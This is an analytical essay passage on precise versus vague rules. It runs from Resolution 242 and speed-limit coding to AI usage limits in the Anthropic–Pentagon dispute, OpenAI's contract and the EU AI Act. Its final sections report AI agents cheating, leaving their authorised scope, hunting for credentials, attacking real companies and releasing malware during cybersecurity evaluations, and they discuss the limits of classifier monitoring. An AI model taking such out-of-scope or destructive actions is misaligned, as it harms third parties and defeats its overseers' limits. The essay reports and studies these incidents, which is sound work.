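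| Cases | List, without mistakes | Standard, without mistakes | List, with mistakes | Standard, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $51,000 | $21,000 | $63,500 | $26,000 |
| 150 | $53,000 | $53,000 | $90,500 | $68,000 |
| 300 | $56,000 | $101,000 | $131,000 | $131,000 |
| 1,000 | $70,000 | $325,000 | $320,000 | $425,000 |

If the list let in harmful vehicles in 7 percent of cases instead of 4, both options would cost 420 dollars per case, and the drafting cost would never be recovered, however many cases arose.

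The town could also write a better list. Kaplow argues that the choice between a rule and a standard is separate from how detailed the law should be. A rule can be crude or elaborate, and much of what people dislike about rules is really crudeness. Suppose that for 80,000 dollars the town could get a longer list that made no more mistakes than the keeper's own judgment and was as quick to apply as the short one. The longer list would be a better choice than the short list after 200 cases, and better than the standard after 250. At those prices the short list would never be the best choice, however many cases there were. But longer lists are usually slower to apply, and a town that expects thirty cases a year may not want to pay for one.

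Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires, and that a rule makes this easier than a standard that somebody will interpret only after they have acted. This advantage disappears if people don't look up the law in either form. A standard also makes excuses easier to make. A driver may know that parking outside would have been easy, but a judge who has to decide what was reasonable will find that hard to check.

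The calculation works best for parks, taxes and traffic, where similar cases recur and one government can add up the costs. On a ceasefire line, a mistake may kill someone who had no part in drafting the rule. The two kinds of mistake can also differ so much in seriousness that their total number is a poor guide. Under South Korea's rule, front-line units will probably miss more real crossings than they would using only South Korea's map. The rule is still sensible if missing a crossing is much less serious than firing at a soldier who hasn't crossed.

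Kaplow also assumes that an adjudicator will eventually fill any gaps the drafters leave in a rule. Diplomats often leave such gaps when there is no adjudicator to fill them.

### A missing article in Resolution 242

In the June 1967 war, Israel captured the Sinai peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. On 22 November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, a British draft setting out principles for peace. The English text calls for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has "des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit", which most naturally means *the* occupied territories, because French would normally use "de territoires" for only some of them.

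The French version therefore favours withdrawal from all the land Israel had captured, while the English version could mean withdrawal from all or only part of it. Under the French wording, Israel would have to leave any given hill in the West Bank, but the English wording doesn't settle whether it would.

Israel and its supporters point out that the Council negotiated over the English text and that the diplomats knew the article was missing. A Latin American draft calling for withdrawal from "all the territories" had failed to get the necessary two-thirds majority in the General Assembly that July, and the British sponsor, Lord Caradon, would not add "all" or "the" in November. The resolution also refers to "secure and recognized boundaries", which suggests that the parties still had to agree on them.

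Arab governments reply that Israel has no right to keep any of the land, because the preamble stresses the "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". They can also argue that English doesn't always need "the" to mean every member of a group, since an order to remove cars parked on the lawn covers every car on it. Before the vote, India's delegate said on the record that his government understood the text to require withdrawal from all the territories, and he then voted for it.

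The drafting history seems to favour the Israeli account of why the article is missing, since the diplomats considered a wording with "all" and could not get it adopted. But this shows only that the Council didn't agree on full withdrawal, not that it agreed to let Israel keep any particular territory.

A precise text would almost certainly have failed. Egypt, Jordan and Israel could each accept the vague one while telling their own publics different things about it, and it served as a basis for later talks. In their 1979 peace treaty, Egypt and Israel replaced the vague wording with an actual border. By 1982 Israel had left Sinai, roughly nine-tenths of the land it had captured, except for a few disputed spots such as Taba. Those went to the tribunal that ruled in 1988. Postponing the question worked well for Sinai because both governments wanted a settlement and later settled it themselves.

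Nobody has settled what "territories" in Resolution 242 means for the West Bank and the Golan Heights. The special representative requested by the Security Council could only promote agreement, not decide what the word meant. Meanwhile, Israel held the land and built settlements there, so each year of delay made full withdrawal harder. Deliberate vagueness is easiest to defend when no party can use the delay to change conditions on the ground, and in 1967 Israel plainly could. Even so, the realistic alternative that November was no resolution, and Israel would have held the same land without one.

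### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

A speed limit seems like the opposite of Resolution 242, because it names a number and a machine can measure the driver's speed. In many places, speeding is also a strict liability offence. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, explains that this makes a driver who speeds liable whatever the reason. A court needn't ask what the driver intended, so a speed limit should be one of the easiest laws to turn into a program.

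Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti fitted a sensor to a car and recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. They gave the recording to 52 programmers, whom Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, describes as computer science students. Working independently, each programmer wrote a program that compared the speeds with the limit and issued mock tickets. Hartzog and Conti presented their paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, at Stanford Law School in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

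Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. One group of programmers had been told to follow the letter of the law, another to follow its intent, and a third to follow a detailed specification that had been reviewed for legal accuracy. The programs that followed the letter issued far more tickets than those that followed the intent. The specification reduced the differences within its group but didn't eliminate them.

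The speeds and the limit were the same for everyone, but they left some questions open, including how to count offences. According to a passage of the paper reprinted in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether a run of consecutive readings was a single one, and whether the length of the run should affect how serious it was. A police officer with a speed gun rarely has to decide this, because the officer takes one reading and stops the car.

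A hypothetical driver goes 58 miles per hour where the limit is 55, for a total of ten minutes over four separate stretches. A sensor reads her speed once per second.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 600 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 4 |
| The whole trip | 1 |
| Only speeds more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

All four programs enforce a limit of 55. Changing it to 55.00 would make the number more precise but would not bring the programs' results closer together, because the legislature never specified what counts as one offence or how much tolerance to allow. Armies that count border crossings have the same problem. If three soldiers step over a line, go back and return an hour later, that could be counted as one crossing, two or six.

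The experiment used one car on one drive, and its programmers had no legal training. A police force would review the software before letting it issue 600 fines for one commute. The first two groups also differed partly because the researchers had given them different instructions. The third group is more informative, since its programmers still produced different results after the obvious questions had been answered.

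*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later paper by some of the same researchers, argues that inefficiency and indeterminacy are valuable in enforcement and that governments should preserve some of both. Legislators write many laws on the assumption that officers will overlook most minor violations. If a speeding ticket costs 200 dollars and the police catch one speeding trip in a hundred, the average penalty is two dollars per trip. A perfect sensor would raise it to 200 dollars without any change in the law.

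This is a good reason to review a law's penalties before automating its enforcement, but a weaker reason to keep enforcement inefficient. The legislature could instead lower the fine to two dollars, and every driver would then face the same penalty. An officer's leniency may help a parent who is rushing to hospital, but it may also depend on the driver's accent.

### When the coders know the law

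In *Encoding Legislation* (2023), Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley had several legally trained people encode the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. The coders' versions differed, but they became much more alike when the researchers combined manual and automated checks on whether the code followed the formal language and its conventions. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how to write code and had little to do with copyright.

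The rest was harder to remove. Some sentences had more than one possible grammatical structure, and the meaning of some provisions depended on other parts of the Act or on other texts. The researchers recommend a separate legal review to bring the code closer to how courts interpret the statute. They accept that even this can't settle everything in advance, because some questions depend on facts that nobody knows until a case arises. Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. Similar code is evidence that they followed the same conventions, but a court may still read the statute differently.

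Mixed teams don't seem to be a complete answer either. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (2022) reports early results from an experiment in which experts in law and computer science, alone or in teams, built a tool to advise ordinary people on whether a statute applied to them. The legal experts and programmers varied considerably in how they understood the task's legal text.

### Repairs and their price

The easiest way to fix an imprecise rule is to publish test cases with it. A legislature could attach one recorded drive to its speed limit and state how many tickets the drive should produce. A programmer whose code would issue 600 would then discover the mismatch before anyone was fined. Negotiators defining a buffer zone could likewise state whether it allows a policeman with a pistol, or a soldier whose rifle is in a parked truck. Agreeing on the answers is the difficult part. Each test case forces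 the parties to argue now about a question they might never have had to settle. In November 1967, one test case, such as whether Israel must leave East Jerusalem, would have been enough to prevent the adoption of Resolution 242. Test cases also don't settle situations that don't resemble them, and a programmer can write code that passes all of them but fails on the next drive.

Another repair is a precise rule with a general exception. The park could ban everything on its list "unless the keeper finds that the vehicle would neither disturb nor endanger visitors", and Fuller's truck could go on its pedestal. The exception brings back some of the expense of judging vehicles individually, which the list was meant to avoid. In the earlier example, judging a vehicle costs 320 dollars and keeping out a harmless one costs 500 dollars. If the keeper always judges correctly, the exception is worth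 having only when at least 64 percent of the requests are justified. The exception also doesn't keep out the harmful vehicles that the list lets in, which were the more expensive mistake. The town would need a general prohibition for those as well, and the rule would then be close to a standard again.

A narrow exception keeps more of the rule intact. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Boundary Commission's exception for "manifest impracticability" was narrow, so the Commission didn't have to negotiate over every village on the border, but people whose village the border divided were worse off.

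Somebody has to apply a rule's exceptions and decide the cases that no test covers. The parties can name a person or body in the agreement to interpret the rule and give it the last word. This brings fees and delay, and each party has to accept that it may lose. Egypt and Israel accepted these drawbacks in their dispute over Taba, but South Korea and the United Nations Command, though allies, have not agreed on an interpreter. Choosing the interpreter before a dispute helps, because neither side yet knows which answer it will want.

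A company that lets an AI assistant use its test systems can appoint one of its own engineers to have the last word on what the rules allow. If the company buys the assistant from a supplier whose contract limits what customers may do with it, each organisation may want its own staff to decide.

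## How have limits on AI use become disputed in contracts, laws and company policies?

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, ended up in court after they failed to agree on what the military could use the Claude models for. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

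### Two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024, and in March 2025 the defence department got a version built for national security work. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the usage policy for this version dropped some civilian restrictions but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic knew of no objection from the department at the time, according to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

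That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's own AI platform, and the department asked for terms allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept the two exceptions.

Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons publicly in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). US law lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A ban on unlawful surveillance would therefore allow much of what worried him. He also argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human.

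The department held that a supplier should have no say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, told Amodei that the limits were "just not workable", according to emails in the court record quoted by The Next Web (2026). In a later memorandum, he accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". The company replied that it had never asked to approve operations and did not know of any that its limits had obstructed.

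Michael's objection has some merit even if Anthropic never wanted a veto. When a limit is vague, whoever interprets it decides the unclear cases, and a commander can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to do that. But "all lawful uses" is also unclear in some cases. The department's own lawyers would decide those first, and outsiders might never hear of a classified use. The two sides were arguing about who would interpret the limits as well as what the limits should be.

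Anthropic and the department came fairly close to a deal. The Decoder, citing The Atlantic, reports that the department's earlier drafts had softened its commitments with phrases like "as appropriate", and that on 27 February it was ready to delete them. The remaining obstacle was data about Americans. Amodei told his staff that the department would accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", Dataconomy reports. If he was right, the talks failed over one of the more precise phrases in the draft. Both sides might have accepted a vaguer phrase, as happened with the missing article in Resolution 242, and argued later over a particular set of phone records.

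Hegseth had set a deadline of 5 p.m. that day. He had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

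### Three test cases

"Mass surveillance" has no numerical threshold. Amodei said fully autonomous weapons take humans out of the loop "entirely", which leaves unclear whether an officer with three seconds to stop an attack is still in the loop. He justified the weapons limit by saying that today's models are unreliable, so the limit should lapse once they improve, but he did not specify what error rate would be low enough.

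Three hypothetical cases show where the wordings differ. The last column uses the published text of the department's agreement with OpenAI, a rival developer.

| Case | Anthropic's two exceptions | "All lawful uses" | OpenAI's published clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts buy a million Americans' location records and have the model list everyone who attended a protest | Forbidden, going by Amodei's examples | Allowed if the purchase and the analysis are legal | Unclear in the first version, forbidden after an addition in March |
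| A search for a foreign spy also pulls in 50,000 Americans' messages | Undetermined: is this "mass" surveillance if nobody was looking for them? | Allowed if the search follows intelligence law | Probably allowed, since the surveillance of Americans is not deliberate |
| A drone picks and attacks a target while an officer watches and can abort | Undetermined: is the officer in the loop? | Depends on the law of war and other applicable law | Depends on whether law or department policy requires more human control than that |

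Anthropic and the department could have settled cases like these in an annex. That might not have saved the deal, because they probably disagreed outright on the first case.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract clauses in the same post prohibit less. They allow "all lawful purposes" and bar the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

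The department writes its own policy. Its January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that doesn't require a human to approve each attack. The clause on its own may therefore permit a weapon that OpenAI's red line forbids. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the department can't loosen the limit by rewriting them. In the published clauses, however, the directive's date appears only beside a requirement to test autonomous systems, and the words about human control have no date.

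On surveillance, the first version banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Monitoring with a few constraints would arguably have been allowed, and records that anyone can buy may not count as private. The Intercept (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced stricter terms after widespread criticism of the vague wording. The terms added on 2 March ban deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, expressly including the use of commercially acquired personal data.

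This closes much of the gap that Amodei had pointed to. But the limit now covers only intentional surveillance, so anyone checking it needs evidence of what the analysts intended. OpenAI also says the department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. That limit is much easier to check because it depends on whether an agency has an account.

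OpenAI also claims that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Its models run only in the cloud, where it uses programs called classifiers to look for forbidden uses. Staff with security clearances also work alongside the department. By contrast, Anthropic says that once Claude was in operational use through a partner's platform, it could not monitor the model or see directly what the department did with it.

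In a memo to his staff, Amodei called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports his argument that a model lacks information about whether a human will review its output or whether the data it is analysing come from Americans, and that a user can misinform it. Amodei was attacking a competitor, and he apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), but his technical point still seems right for surveillance. A classifier may have a table of phone locations but not the invoice for it, so it lacks the information needed to decide the case. The same point counts against the limits that Anthropic itself had written, which the company had even less means of checking.

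His argument is weaker against the cloud-only condition, because OpenAI can verify where its own models run. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. A drone that has lost radio contact would need one, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a working link.

The public can check even less than the companies can. In September 2026 The Intercept published records, which it had sued to obtain, of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

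### What the courts decided

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, given it no notice or hearing, and gone beyond the statute, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The department had based its case on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivery, but the government later abandoned that claim.

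The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case ran, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply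 chain risk*.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because they address different stages. Lin was concerned with access after delivery, which Anthropic doesn't have. The majority in Washington was concerned with restrictions that the company trains into a model before delivery. Anthropic agrees that it can influence its models at that stage, but points out that the government tests and approves every model before using it in operations, which makes a hidden restriction more likely to be noticed.

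The courts reviewed how the government had treated a supplier it disagreed with. Neither ruling settled what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and no one else with authority over both sides interpreted those limits. Lin's March order expressly declined to decide the policy question, because everyone agreed that the department could stop using Claude and find a supplier with fewer conditions.

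The designation upheld in Washington bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

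### A number in the EU AI Act

The European Union took a different approach in its AI Act of 2024, which sets a numerical threshold for one of its boundaries and names a body to decide disputes about it. Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications).

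For most language models, a common approximation is

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the line. If the company then uses another 5 × 10²⁴ operations for further training, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which puts the model above the line.

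A threshold for training computation is only useful if everyone counts the same operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include later training and the generation of synthetic training data, as well as the first large training run. They let developers choose their own estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 11.7 × 10²⁴, which could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. A strict check would leave the question undetermined, but in practice it is settled by the developer's honest estimate.

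A developer whose model reaches the computation threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The threshold settles most cases easily, and the Commission uses its judgment for the unusual ones.

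The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can acquire many of its abilities with much less computation. A model can also get better results by working longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training computation. Nor can the Commission tell from the figure whether a developer has removed material on pathogens from the training data.

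Critics also say that fixed thresholds go out of date. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need about 6 × 10²³ in 2028, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed it. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold, but developers planning next year's models would rather know the figure in advance.

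Developers can also game numerical thresholds. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the main threshold. Companies that modify someone else's model have a similar incentive, because under the guidelines they normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The Commission can designate models below the main threshold, which reduces the benefit of stopping just short of it, but only if the Commission finds out what the model can do.

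### Thresholds in words

In their safety frameworks, AI companies try to describe the danger directly by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These thresholds can cover a dangerous small model that a computation threshold would miss, but somebody still has to measure the model's ability.

Anthropic, for example, tests whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. Even with a numerical threshold, the result depends on how progress is measured, which period is used as the baseline and how long the faster pace must last to count as "sustained". A company could also double its pace by buying more chips, so it has to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

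Suppose progress on some index is normally ten points a year, and each reading may be off by two points. The change between two readings may then be off by four. After three months, normal progress would be 2.5 points and doubled progress five, and the error is too large to tell them apart. The two ranges separate only after *T* years, when

**10*T* + 4 < 20*T* − 4**

which gives *T* > 0.8, or nearly ten months. By then the company would have made about 19 months' worth of normal progress under safeguards meant for the slower pace. A shorter test would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. (The index and its error are invented, but any test for a sustained change has this problem.)

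OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. The 2025 version describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. That version doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", or how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not under stricter controls. On 1 September, it declared that the model had reached the level.

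"Cannot rule out" is the check function's undetermined answer, and OpenAI's default was to restrict work before it had a final answer. That is sensible when a missed danger could be much worse than a delay. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and announced the result itself. It declared a level that was inconvenient for its product, which is some evidence of good faith. A less scrupulous company could keep a model just under the threshold of "many" by choosing which systems to test it on. Outsiders would find this harder to catch than an understated count of training operations, which they can compare with the number of chips and how long they ran.

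More than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers wanted any treaty to include auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. Anthropic and the department had no such verification or oversight body for their two exceptions.

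## Do AI systems keep to permissions stated in words?

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself. It has to apply its limits at every step, usually with nobody to ask, whereas Anthropic and the defence department could argue for weeks about what a limit covered.

Suppose the assistant from the first section, which "may use the company's test systems", wipes a customer database. It might have found the database on a test machine and taken "use" to include deleting data, which the instruction doesn't rule out. Or the instruction might have banned deletion outright, and the assistant deleted the data anyway. Or the assistant might have followed a clear instruction, but somebody had mistakenly listed a live customer machine as a test system.

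The company would need a different remedy for each failure. A better definition of "use" would remove the ambiguity, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from ignoring a plain ban. That would take different training or a technical block. If the list is wrong, somebody has to correct it. Real incidents tend to mix these failures, so it takes some work to tell which one caused the harm.

### Five judges and 56 rules

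Developers train many models on written principles and use other models to judge which responses comply. If the judging models apply the same principle differently, the training signal is inconsistent.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A passenger had told GPT-4 that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them any longer would do more harm than good. Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction, can support both decisions.

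A larger test used 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, each reworded as a rule for a chatbot's responses. Five openly available models judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

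The first of these results is less alarming than it looks, because one dissenting judge is enough for a conversation to count as a disagreement. If each of the five judges independently departed from the usual answer in only 13 percent of cases, they would still disagree in half the conversations. But a disagreement rate of 85 percent is poor, since five judges tossing coins would disagree in about 94 percent of conversations.

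He and colleagues also used a measure that separates a lone dissenter from an even split. It is the Shannon entropy of the judges' answers:

**D = −Σ *p* log₂ *p***

Here *p* is the share of judges who give a particular answer, and the sum runs over the possible answers. *D* is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers then gave the judges instructions for interpreting the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. One instruction asked for a narrow reading that stuck to the text, another for a broad reading that followed the rule's purpose, and ten more came from the maxims that courts use to interpret statutes. For each rule, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had none of these instructions. Only a few of the instructions reduced disagreement about the rule on humanity's benefit, while many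 reduced it for a rule against making assumptions about the user. He and colleagues also found that rewriting ambiguous rules reduced disagreement.

Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right, because those who all read a rule narrowly may agree on an answer that its writer would reject, like Hart's mechanical judge with the toy car. The study probably overstates how much models would disagree about an agent's scope, because most of the 56 rules are standards about tone and character. A rule to "demonstrate caution" leaves far more to judgment than a rule to stay off every machine that isn't on a list.

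### One specification, three judges

In a second study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked at a longer document. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had models write requests for which no answer could fully satisfy both values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

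Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. In more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

That figure is weak evidence about ambiguous wording, because the four companies train their models on different documents and may want different behaviour. OpenAI's models are a better test because they are all trained on a single published specification. The researchers had three judge models read the whole specification and decide whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied. All five failed in 1.1 percent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1 percent of scenarios where they had disagreed strongly with one another.

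Zhang and colleagues infer that the specification is at fault in many of these cases, because if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Their example is a request for information that could be misused or could serve legitimate research. Answering it risks violating the safety principles, and refusing violates a principle to assume good intentions. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because five models from one company can also share a flaw. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers read as a departure from the specification's instruction to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

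The three judges often disagreed too. They assessed 5,000 answers, of which Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 percent as problematic and the other two, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 36 percent each. Any two of them agreed on about 72 percent of answers on average. Some of that is luck, because two judges who flagged 40 percent of answers at random would still agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the judges got from chance towards perfect agreement:

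**κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42**

By the usual convention this is moderate agreement.

In one of the disputed cases, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because omitting two well-established theories made it inaccurate. People would also disagree about this, and the specification doesn't settle whether a curriculum is accurate if everything in it is true but it deliberately omits those theories. The researchers checked such cases and attributed most of the disagreement to differences of interpretation, finding few plain mistakes.

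The scenarios were designed to provoke conflict, so these percentages don't apply to everyday use. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may read more carefully, but any contradiction in the text would remain.

### Out of scope

Scope rules for agents are usually simpler than principles about objectivity, but models still break them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach a goal. The figure therefore includes both attempts to do something explicitly banned and attempts to go beyond a scope that the task may have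 described loosely.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim relies on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the exercise. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such actions.

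OpenAI, however, says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It bases this partly on a simulation of internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that the simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra used a service's credential to read Slack messages.

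Astra crossed its limits less than half as often as Sol in OpenAI's simulation and more than four times as often in AISI's test. Both results can be correct. One serious flag per 1,600 tasks is a far lower rate than 29 percent, but the tests differed. Most coding tasks presumably give a model little to gain by leaving its scope, while AISI was looking for one particular violation with the filters off. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested but notes that this doesn't show it will keep to its scope everywhere.

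OpenAI was less satisfied with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved it partly because it didn't stay within its permitted scope well enough, Rai reported. This suggests that OpenAI now treats staying within scope as a condition for release. The decision doesn't show why the model fell short, because a count of violations can't distinguish a model that misread its limits from one that understood them and carried on. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the wording or the circumstances and run the model again, as Anthropic did after its models got into other organisations' systems.

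### "No internet access"

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. The prompts wrongly stated that Claude was offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look.

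The prompts included the factual statement "You have no internet access" but no instruction to stay off the internet if access turned out to be available. The statement was wrong because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, a company called Irregular.

The three models involved went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7's target was a fictional company, but a real company had a website under the same name. In four runs, the model attacked the real company even after recognising that it was real. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but later concluded that the internet was simulated. The exercise shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then searched elsewhere, broke into an unrelated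 company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

OpenAI had a very similar incident with the same testing partner, Irregular. Its models were also told they were offline, and one exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards, and OpenAI set out to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and stop conditions with outside testers.

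In July Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It thought Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in and out of scope. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem.

### The same run with different words

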